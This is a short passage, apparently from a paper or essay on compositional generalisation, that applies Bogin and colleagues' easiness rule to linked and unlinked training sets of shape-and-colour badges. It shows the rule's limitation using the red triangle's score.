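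Bogin and colleagues' rule can partly tell the sets apart. If we judge shapes and colours only by their partners in training, the four test badges have easiness scores of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2 for the linked set, and all score 0 for the unlinked set. But the red triangle scores 0 for the linked set even though that set determines its price as exactly as the prices of the other three badges.
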